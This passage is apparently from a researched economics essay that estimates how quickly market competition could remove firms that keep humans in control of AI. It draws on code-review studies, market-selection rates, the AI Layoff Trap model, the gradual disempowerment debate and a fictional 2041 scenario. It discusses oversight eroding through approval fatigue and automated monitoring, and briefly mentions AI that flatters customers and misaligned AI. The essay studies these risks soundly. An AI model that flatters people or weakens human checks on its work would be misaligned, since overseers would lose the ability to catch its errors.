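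Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so later answers may not be comparable with these.

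Hazan (2026) reports in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* that the share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years. But many adopters use AI lightly. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most American firms use AI not very intensively or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity has been small so far.

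### What executives report

The broadest evidence on productivity comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used some form of AI, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning, but 89% of the executives said that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain across all firms was 0.29%. If all of it came from the firms that use AI, those firms gained about 0.4% on average.

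The survey could miss a few very large gains. Executives chose from ranges of productivity gain, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that doubled its productivity would look the same as one that gained 7%. But few firms reported gains of any size.

Executives expect larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% overall and about 2.3% in the United States. Their one-year forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been accurate, but they have much less experience forecasting the effects of a new technology. British executives raised their three-year forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year, while the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%. The survey also closed before most of 2026's growth in the use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

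### Better firms adopt first

Firms that use AI are more productive than firms that do not, but many of them were already more productive before they adopted it. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) presents OECD research on up to 15 countries that compares AI users with non-users of similar size and age in the same industry. AI users generally have higher sales per worker. When the researchers also adjust for human and technological capital, such as computer specialists and other digital tools, the advantage remains statistically significant in only two countries.

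This adjustment may remove too much, because a firm may hire computer specialists to use AI, and their contribution is then part of AI's effect. The data also end in 2023, so they mostly describe AI from before chatbots and agents became widespread.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern among American public companies. The median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-buyer. Companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to buy it, even after adjusting for size and industry. Among buyers, however, revenue per employee had no meaningful link with how much text the AI produced per employee.

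Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that the report's revenue figures date from before the companies began using the product. They therefore can't show whether AI later raised revenue. Forlini also notes that three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and that OpenAI paid the other two.

### Heavy users and typical users

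The gap in how much firms use AI is growing much faster than any measured gap in productivity. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by output tokens per active user, where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces. The top tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. The ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing.

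An 8.3-fold gap in tokens could reflect a much smaller gap in output. Agents write far more text than chatbots to complete a task, and by June Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of OpenAI's business customers' tokens. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value. In *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026), OpenAI's chief economist says that accurately measuring the return on AI spending is "frankly difficult to do".

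According to OpenAI, the heaviest users of AI set rules for what agents may do and how people review the riskier decisions. If so, a company can be far ahead of its industry in AI use and still have to spend time on human oversight.

Job growth may be a poor guide to which of these firms are succeeding. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11% below its earlier path relative to non-adopters, because the smaller adopters hired fewer people. In estimates of responsiveness based on jobs, these firms would appear to be losing ground.

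### What human review costs in software

None of these surveys covers whether a person must approve what the AI does. The closest evidence comes from software companies, where a second engineer traditionally reads each proposed code change before it goes into the product.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all, using data from 718 firms. Agents increased code output by 30%. But the number of finished tasks rose by too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent back more changes for revision.

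If review alone held back the extra code, a firm that dropped review could finish roughly 16% more work with the same engineers (1.30/1.12). That probably overstates the gain, since some of the code needed the revisions. Engineers' time is also only part of a company's costs.

One software firm largely shifted its code review from people to machines in less than a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used records of 802 developers at the firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of approved code changes per engineer. The firm was close to that goal in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes and each human reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

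The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. The reduction in human review therefore did no visible damage, though security flaws and design mistakes can take years to appear. The company still had human reviewers, so a count of firms with human oversight would have shown no change.

Like the iron ore mines, this firm stayed in business and relaxed a costly practice. The change took ten months and needed no threat of closure. But this is only one firm, it placed no limits on employees' use of AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound.

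There is less evidence on how much work checking takes outside software. Hazan cites research by Workday, a business software company, which found that workers spend 37% to 40% of the time AI saves them on reviewing, correcting and verifying its output. Some of that work would remain even without a formal approval rule, because a person or another AI system would still have to fix the errors.

### What reviewers catch

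Whether human code review is worth the time depends on how many mistakes people find that an AI reviewer would miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from public projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change went into the product, and the rest were found later. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

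These results make it possible to estimate how people and AI would do apart and together on this set of bugs.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The original human reviewers | 50 |
| Best AI reviewer | 72 |
| Both | 82 |

The AI reviewer catches more of these bugs than people do, but people catch more than a third of the ones it misses. The human score of 50 depends on how the researchers chose the bugs, so the true human rate could be higher or lower. People would match the AI if they caught about 76% of the bugs that are ever found. The test also doesn't count false alarms, which waste engineers' time.

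AI code reviewers are improving quickly. The best model of February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the best model of July caught 71.9%. The models did much worse on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Human reviewers are probably more valuable for private code, which is what most companies have.

People and AI do not always work together as well as the table implies. The benchmark paper cites an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. In an older experiment that Hazan describes, management consultants were given a task poorly suited to GPT-4, and those who used the model were 19% less likely to get the right answer than those working alone. Having the final say did not protect the consultants from the model's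 mistakes. A firm pays as much for a reviewer who trusts the AI too readily as for a careful one, but the careful reviewer catches more mistakes.

### When review pays for itself

The oversight cost is negative when the mistakes people catch would have cost more than their time. Suppose 100 code changes contain 20 bugs, and a person spends an hour reviewing each change at $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. At the rates in the table, people catch about two bugs that the AI reviewer misses, so each extra bug costs about $5,000 to catch. Review raises profit if these extra bugs would have done more than $5,000 of damage each on average, including repairs, compensation and lost customers. A bug in a payment system could easily do that much damage, unlike a misaligned button.

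If better AI reviewers halve the number of bugs that only people catch, the threshold doubles to $10,000, though the average mistake may also cost more if the AI takes on bigger decisions.

A firm can lower the threshold by choosing which changes to check. If the riskiest tenth of the changes contain one of the two extra bugs, a person can catch it for $1,000 by reviewing only those. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) similarly advises companies to combine agents with clear permissions, governance and human review. OpenAI has an interest in preventing accidents that would put customers off its products, but its customers also have an interest in avoiding those accidents.

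These studies measure hours and bugs but not the cost of lawsuits or lost clients. They show that review can be worth the time it takes, but not how often it is. Code review is also a narrow form of human control that does not cover decisions such as whether the company should enter a new market. Mistakes in those decisions are rarer, costlier and harder to test for than mistakes in code.

### Low, middle and high values for the oversight cost

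Nobody has measured the oversight cost for a whole firm, so any value is an assumption. One way to choose plausible values is to start from the time that AI saves. If AI saves a share x of a firm's working time before anyone checks its output, and human checking uses up a share c of that saving, then:

oversight cost = ln[(1 − x + c × x) / (1 − x)]

The table sets c at 0.4, the top of Workday's range, and assumes that a firm without human review loses nothing through extra mistakes. Output per hour is relative to that of a firm without AI.

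| Assumed value | Time AI saves before checking | Output per hour with human review | Output per hour without it | Oversight cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1 log point |
| Middle | 20% | 1.14 | 1.25 | about 10 log points |
| High | 60% | 1.56 | 2.5 | about 50 log points |

The evidence somewhat supports the column for firms with human review. The low case is close to the 1.4% gain that executives expect over three years. The middle case is slightly above the largest rise in finished work consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. The high case is similar to the 1.5-fold rise in code changes that He and colleagues link to AI use at their company. The column for firms without review depends entirely on the assumptions.

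These losses apply in full only to firms that spend nearly all their money on labour, as some professional services firms do. In a factory where labour has a weight of 0.25, the middle value would reduce TFP by only about 2.5 log points, though the loss would be larger if waiting for approval also left machines idle.

The productivity gap created by human review could be larger than the high value. If AI saved 90% of working time and checking used up 40% of the saving, a firm without review would produce 4.6 times as much per hour as a firm with it, a gap of about 150 log points. But a firm under that much pressure would probably check less before it gave up control altogether. If people reviewed only the riskiest decisions and this used up 5% of the saving, the gap in the high case would fall from about 50 log points to 7.

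## How fast measured selection would remove firms that keep humans in control

Given a value for the oversight cost and a measured strength of market selection, the share equation can be used to calculate how quickly firms that keep humans in control would lose market share. Suppose these firms have 90% of an industry's business and automated rivals have the rest. For the human-controlled share to fall to 10%, its log odds must fall by 4.39, so the time in years is 4.39 divided by the yearly difference in growth between the two groups.

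Decker and colleagues' reported growth advantages, divided by one standard deviation of productivity, give responsiveness per log unit (100 log points). They did not estimate how long a costly practice would last, so the times in this section are new calculations from their figures.

| Type of plant | Growth advantage per year | Standard deviation | Responsiveness per log unit |
|---|---|---|---|
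| High-tech, mature firms, 2000s | 3 points | 40 log points | 0.075 |
| Other manufacturing, mature firms | 5 points | 37 log points | 0.135 |
| High-tech, young firms, 1990s | 16 points | 40 log points | 0.40 |

If responsiveness is 0.135, human-controlled firms that are 10 log points less productive than their rivals grow 1.35 points a year more slowly. Their share then takes about 325 years (4.39/0.0135) to fall from 90% to 10%.

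| Productivity gap | Years at 0.075 | Years at 0.135 | Years at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 log points | 590 | 325 | 110 |
| 50 log points | 117 | 65 | 22 |
| Twofold (69 log points) | 85 | 47 | 16 |
| Tenfold (230 log points) | 25 | 14 | 5 |

The first two rows use the middle and high values for the oversight cost. At the middle value, human control would take more than a century to become rare even if every plant responded as strongly as young high-tech plants did in the 1990s.

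Counting a closure as a 100% loss of jobs instead of 200% would cut the middle figure from 0.135 to about 0.095. If only 40% of the measured variance in productivity is real, correcting for survey errors would multiply the figure by about 2.5. Together, the two corrections would shorten the 325 years to about 190, and the 47 years for a twofold gap to about 27.

Closures alone would work far more slowly. In Foster and colleagues' eleven industries, about 20% of plants closed within five years. For a plant with physical productivity one standard deviation (26 log points) lower, charging the same price, the rate was about 21.6%. With 78.4% surviving instead of 80%, the number of less productive plants would fall by only 2% relative to the others every five years, and would take about 170 years to halve.

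American retail provides a longer-term check on the growth figures. Decker and colleagues report that single-shop firms fell from half of the sector to a third between 1977 and 2007, almost entirely because of national chains that were about 30 log points more productive. The single-shop firms' log odds fell by 0.69 in 30 years, or 2.3 log points a year. Dividing that rate by the productivity gap gives a responsiveness of 0.077, almost the same as the lowest figure in the table. This is only one sector, and the chains had other advantages, but the estimate includes new stores and closures as well as the growth of existing stores. At that pace, a fall in share from 90% to 10% would take about 190 years.

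### A cost that lasts or grows

An oversight rule lasts, unlike most of the productivity gaps in the data, so owners should respond to it more strongly. If owners value next year's profit at 95% of this year's, a 10-log-point loss that shrinks by 35% each year equals losing 26 log points of one year's output, while a permanent 10-log-point loss equals losing 200. That gives owners nearly eight times as much reason to respond to the permanent loss. If growth responded in proportion, the 325 years would fall to about 43.

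But a fixed productivity loss may never remove most of these firms. Decker and colleagues' model has no closures or new firms, and a firm that loses 10 log points of productivity stops shrinking once its workforce has shrunk by about 20 log points. The human-controlled share would therefore fall only from 90% to 88%. For it to fall to 10%, the other firms would have to be nine times as productive.

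The oversight cost is more dangerous if it keeps growing as AI improves. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by the same number of log points every year. The difference in growth rates then rises too, and the time becomes:

t = √[2 × 4.39 / (responsiveness × yearly rise in the cost)]

| Yearly rise in the oversight cost | Years at 0.075 | Years at 0.135 | Years at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 log points | 48 | 36 | 21 |
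| 10 log points | 34 | 26 | 15 |
| 20 log points | 24 | 18 | 10 |

Most of the decline in human-controlled firms' market share comes late. If their rivals' productivity lead grows by 5 log points a year and responsiveness is 0.135, human-controlled firms still have 87% of the industry after ten years, so an observer at that point could easily conclude that competition was harmless. Their share falls to 70% after twenty years and to 10% by year 36, when their rivals are six times as productive.

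### Gaps larger than any in the data

The calculation assumes that doubling the productivity gap doubles the difference in growth. This is reasonable for a twofold gap, which is just under two standard deviations. A tenfold gap is about six standard deviations, so the bottom row of the first table applies the estimates far outside the range of the data behind them.

If human-controlled firms had ten times their automated rivals' costs, selection would probably be harsher than a straight-line extrapolation implies, because they could not sell at their rivals' prices. This might happen suddenly. While automated firms supply only a tenth of the market, the price still has to cover the costs of the human-controlled firms that supply the rest, and the automated firms keep the difference as profit. Once automated firms can supply nearly everyone, the price falls towards their costs, and the remaining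 human-controlled firms lose money on every sale.

The time then depends on how fast the automated firms can build capacity. They must grow ninefold to go from 10% to 90% of a market of constant size, which takes about 12 years if they grow 20% a year and between 5 and 6 years if they grow 50% a year.

### Rivals that grow without hiring

Because Decker and colleagues measured growth in jobs, their estimates may understate how fast automated firms win business. If automated firms need half as many workers for the same sales, human-controlled firms with 50% of an industry's sales have 67% of its jobs.

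Responsiveness can also be measured using investment instead of jobs. Among young firms' high-tech plants in the 1990s, annual equipment investment as a share of existing capital was 8 percentage points higher at plants with productivity one standard deviation above average. By the 2000s the difference was about 3 points. These figures imply a responsiveness of 0.20 in the 1990s and 0.075 in the 2000s, no higher than the figures based on jobs. But they exclude software and rented computing power, where an automated firm would probably expand.

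Job growth leaves out growth in sales per worker, which could be large. If sales per worker grew 5 percentage points a year faster at automated firms than at human-controlled firms, on top of the 1.35-point difference in job growth, the human-controlled share of sales would fall from 90% to 10% in 69 years. With the difference in job growth alone, that would take 325 years.

### Firms that copy themselves

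Hiring and training now limit how fast a productive firm can expand. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that this limit would disappear for a company staffed entirely by AI. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, for the cost of the computing power. It could put copies of one chief executive in every management post. The essay concludes that these firms would grow and be selected at unprecedented speed, though its author is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how they would work.

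Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* explains why copying could matter so much. Companies compete and fail, but a spin-off only loosely resembles its parent, so useful traits blur within a few generations. Yudkowsky uses an equation from evolutionary biology, due to George Price:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

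For a practice that a firm either has or lacks, this is the share equation in another form. If firms with the practice have a growth disadvantage of d and a combined market share of s, the covariance is −d × s × (1 − s). Yudkowsky argues that competition and limited resources do not make this covariance large, and that complex traits build up only if the covariance persists through many rounds of accurate copying.

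Automated firms might meet that condition. But working without a human approver is simple and some firms already do it, so competition does not need many rounds to spread the practice. Copying would matter here mainly because it lets those firms expand quickly.

The model of hiring gives a rough limit on how much faster this could be. If firms could change size instantly, the timing would depend on how quickly AI widened the gap. Each 10 log points of oversight cost would immediately reduce a firm's relative size by about 20 log points. If the cost rose by 10 log points a year, the human-controlled share would take 22 years to fall from 90% to 10%. It would take 15 years if customers switched as readily as in the earlier example of Melitz's model, where the same 10 log points of cost reduce sales by 30. A sudden tenfold gap would cut the share from 90% to 8% at once.

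Automated firms would still need customers and computing power. According to the essay on automated firms, data and intellectual property would become their main protection against rivals. In its example, General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy AI workers with the same skills, without getting Tesla's driving software or the driving data behind it.

### Industries with few firms

Luck averages out across the many plants in Decker and colleagues' data, but not in an industry with two firms. Suppose one firm keeps humans in control and grows 1.35 percentage points a year more slowly on average, while luck moves each firm's yearly growth by about 10 points. After 20 years, the human-controlled firm has about a one-in-three chance of having grown more than its rival.

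A large firm can also use its market power to pay for oversight out of profit. But if that firm makes up half of its industry, its board can end human control across that half in a single meeting, so an average rate of decline is a poor guide to what will happen there.

Automation might itself reduce the number of firms. The essay on automated firms gives two reasons why the first company to automate everything would not take over the whole economy, even though it could make internally whatever it now buys. A very large company risks losing touch with what customers want, and it would still need profits and losses in a market to correct its plans. If one firm did take over, it would have no competitors to force it to drop human oversight.

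### Dropping oversight without closing

All these times assume that no firm changes its practices, which is a serious weakness. The next table uses a responsiveness of 0.135 and assumes that a fixed percentage of the remaining human-controlled business switches to automation each year.

| Business that switches each year | Years with a gap of 10 log points | Years with a twofold gap |
|---|---|---|
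| None | 325 | 47 |
| 1% | 122 | 37 |
| 5% | 38 | 21 |
| 10% | 20 | 14 |
| 20% | 11 | 8 |

At the middle value of the oversight cost, even a small amount of switching has more effect than selection. The switching rates are assumptions, and firms have changed other practices at widely different speeds. The iron ore mines changed their work rules in about two years, while good management had barely spread between the Indian weaving firms after nine.

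The reader comments on Yudkowsky's essay include another example of slow imitation. One reader argued that companies copy each other's successful ideas. Another replied that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control, despite efforts by W. Edwards Deming and others from the 1930s to the mid-1980s.

Owners may have a strong reason to drop human oversight even if competition hardly threatens the firm. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and a profit of $10 million, and its human oversight costs $5 million a year more than it saves. The oversight would slow its growth by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to notice. But dropping it would raise profit by half. If such companies sell for 15 times their yearly profit, a buyer could pay $195 million, 30% more than the company's current value, drop the oversight, and own a company worth $225 million.

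Investors can apply the same pressure without buying the whole company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that investors will move capital to AI-driven firms because AI can work continuously and expand more cheaply than human labour. It also predicts that firms will invest less in training people for tasks that AI may soon take over. A company that later wanted to keep humans in control might struggle to find qualified people.

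New firms can also displace those that keep humans in control, but Decker and colleagues' regression leaves them out because it follows existing plants. American factories that opened between 1977 and 1987 produced 21% of output in 1987. If every new plant were automated and no old plant changed, entry at that pace would take about 93 years to reduce the human-controlled share from 90% to 10%. This is faster than selection on a 10-log-point gap, but much slower than if a tenth of the business switched every year.

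Company law may not stop firms from removing humans from control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes a tax-preparation company whose software reads new tax rules and updates itself. Directors might at first need human specialists to check the updates. The article argues that once the software was better than the specialists, directors could probably meet their legal duties by confirming that it was current and still outperformed people. A company could also move the parts of its business that run on fixed rules into a separate company with no managers.

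Oversight can also weaken without anybody deciding to remove it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers come to trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who hand over a task also lose practice at it, so they get worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operator is least prepared to take over just when the machine fails.

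Inattention and lost skill raise the oversight cost, which gives the board a stronger reason to abolish the reviews. Mitchell and colleagues think firms could slow the decline by adding deliberate pauses before important approvals, rotating reviewers and having them regularly practise the underlying task. Most of these remedies take staff time, so they too would have to prevent enough mistakes to justify their cost.

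### A model where every firm automates

*The AI Layoff Trap* models how all the firms in an industry can change at once without any of them closing. Each firm starts with people doing every task and chooses what share to automate. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so the cost of integrating AI rises as a firm automates more. Displaced workers spend less, which reduces sales for the whole industry. When neither limit of 0% or 100% applies, each firm chooses:

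share automated = (saving − lost sales / N) / k

The saving is the wage for a task minus the cost of having AI do it. Lost sales are the industry's total for each worker displaced. N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly integration gets harder. Each firm counts only its own share of the lost sales because its rivals bear the rest, whereas firms deciding together would count the full loss.

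The paper's illustrative values set the wage at $1 and the cost of AI at 30 cents, so the saving is 70 cents. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's product, so lost sales are 35 cents. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximize their combined profit. Automation adds less than 2 cents of profit per original job at 65%, but would add about 6 cents at 35%.

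No firm can improve its own position by automating less, whatever its rivals do. It would lose some of its savings and still suffer most of the fall in sales. More competitors make the problem worse because each firm then bears less of the harm it causes. A single firm would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms 70% each.

New firms do not solve this, because entry increases N. The exception is when automation has no integration costs and starting a firm is moderately expensive. One more entrant would then make automation worthwhile for every firm and eliminate the profit it hoped to earn, so it stays out and no firm automates.

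In the model, human work disappears from an industry even though every firm survives, which fits the objection well. But the model is about layoffs and lost sales, and oversight is at most one of the tasks. In the example, people keep 35% of the work because the last tasks are too expensive to automate, and oversight might be among them. If k fell by 35%, however, each firm would automate everything.

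The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product is also extreme. If they spent 2%, each of the seven firms would still automate about 70% of its tasks, but they would automate about as much if they acted together. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that modelling a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs also reduce spending in other industries. Either way, a firm may remove human work because it is profitable, even when this doesn't harm rivals.

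The paper's example of a company cutting human work before any threat of closure is the payments firm Block, which announced in February 2026 that it would cut nearly half its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such announcements can encourage other firms to follow, but a job cut attributed to AI may have other causes and does not show who still approves the important decisions.

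### How strong the pressure is

If firms give up human control by choice, owners can refuse and governments can forbid it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, asks how strong the selection pressure is compared with people's reasons for keeping control. It points out that there are few leading AI companies and few leading countries, and that governments can regulate companies. If AI systems were truthful, they could also warn the people in charge about where competition was leading.

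The measured rates support part of this reply. Suppose human-controlled firms have 90% of an industry and the law takes ten years to catch up. At a responsiveness of 0.135, their share would fall over that time to 89% with a 10-log-point productivity gap, 78% with a twofold gap, and 29% with a tenfold gap. Unless the gap is very large, a firm that keeps oversight while it waits for a common rule probably loses little market share to its rivals, though its owners give up the extra profit in the meantime.

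Agreement between firms is harder. In the seven-firm example, if four agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would each automate 50% of their tasks, while the other three would still automate 65%. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that a tax of 30 cents per automated task would bring all seven down to 35%, but a tax on profits or a universal basic income would not change how much they automate. It warns that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad.

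*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a more hopeful view of cooperation because the same few companies and governments would deal with each other repeatedly, and each could keep its promises for as long as the others did. *The AI Layoff Trap* disputes this kind of argument because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated, and because automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm later would not undo the damage. Human oversight may be easier to restore than a whole workforce. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost skills, oversight becomes harder to restore each year that people do not practise it.

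According to the notes, losing oversight may also not mean losing control, because an owner could let AI systems run a business unsupervised and still receive the profits. If the systems reliably served the owner's interests, handing over decisions might even increase the owner's influence. The estimate in the notes is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

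The author then makes the best case they can for the opposite view. It assumes about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their products. Owners adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more freedom, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to systems that warn them. The author finds this scenario more convincing than they expected but still unlikely.

In a comment reply, Kulveit disputes that a few dozen people control large companies and states. Kulveit argues that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and that its AI systems would too. Kulveit compares such people to the British king, who can no longer direct the taxes that officials collect in his name. Another reader objects that kings lost most of their power through revolution and the threat of it, so their history is poor evidence for a quiet transfer of power. Productivity data cannot settle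 this disagreement about who would control an automated company.

The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret and override their output. To enforce such a requirement, regulators would have to look at what reviewers actually do, because a person who approves everything after a glance could satisfy a simple check that a human was involved.

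### A fictional timeline

*Looking back from 2041*, a post published as *A brief history of the automated corporation*, describes a scenario, explicitly not a prediction, in which the change happens much faster than the measured rates imply. Companies automate more and more of their work in the early and mid-2030s while managers watch closely for errors, until much of that monitoring is automated too. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Over the mid and late 2030s, many slow adopters go out of business because they cannot compete on price, and by 2041 AI runs a clear majority of new companies.

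The post gives no market shares, but if human-controlled firms fell from 90% to 10% of the economy between 2032 and 2041, their share relative to that of other firms would have to fall by 49 log points a year. Selection alone could do this with a productivity gap of about 3.4 times if every firm responded like a young high-tech plant, but at a responsiveness of 0.135 the gap would have to be about 37 times. If 20% of the remaining human-controlled business also switched each year, a twofold gap would produce the same decline in between eight and nine years. The story includes both selection and switching, since most companies in it automate their own management before the slow adopters fail.

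Some of its early steps have come sooner than it imagined. By April 2026, the software company that had set out to double its code output was relying more on automated reviewers than on human ones.

In the story, nearly every country still requires human directors in 2041, and some still require human officers. The people in these posts increasingly rely on AI for much or all of their work. Companies have kept a human in every post the law requires, so official records would show no loss of human control.
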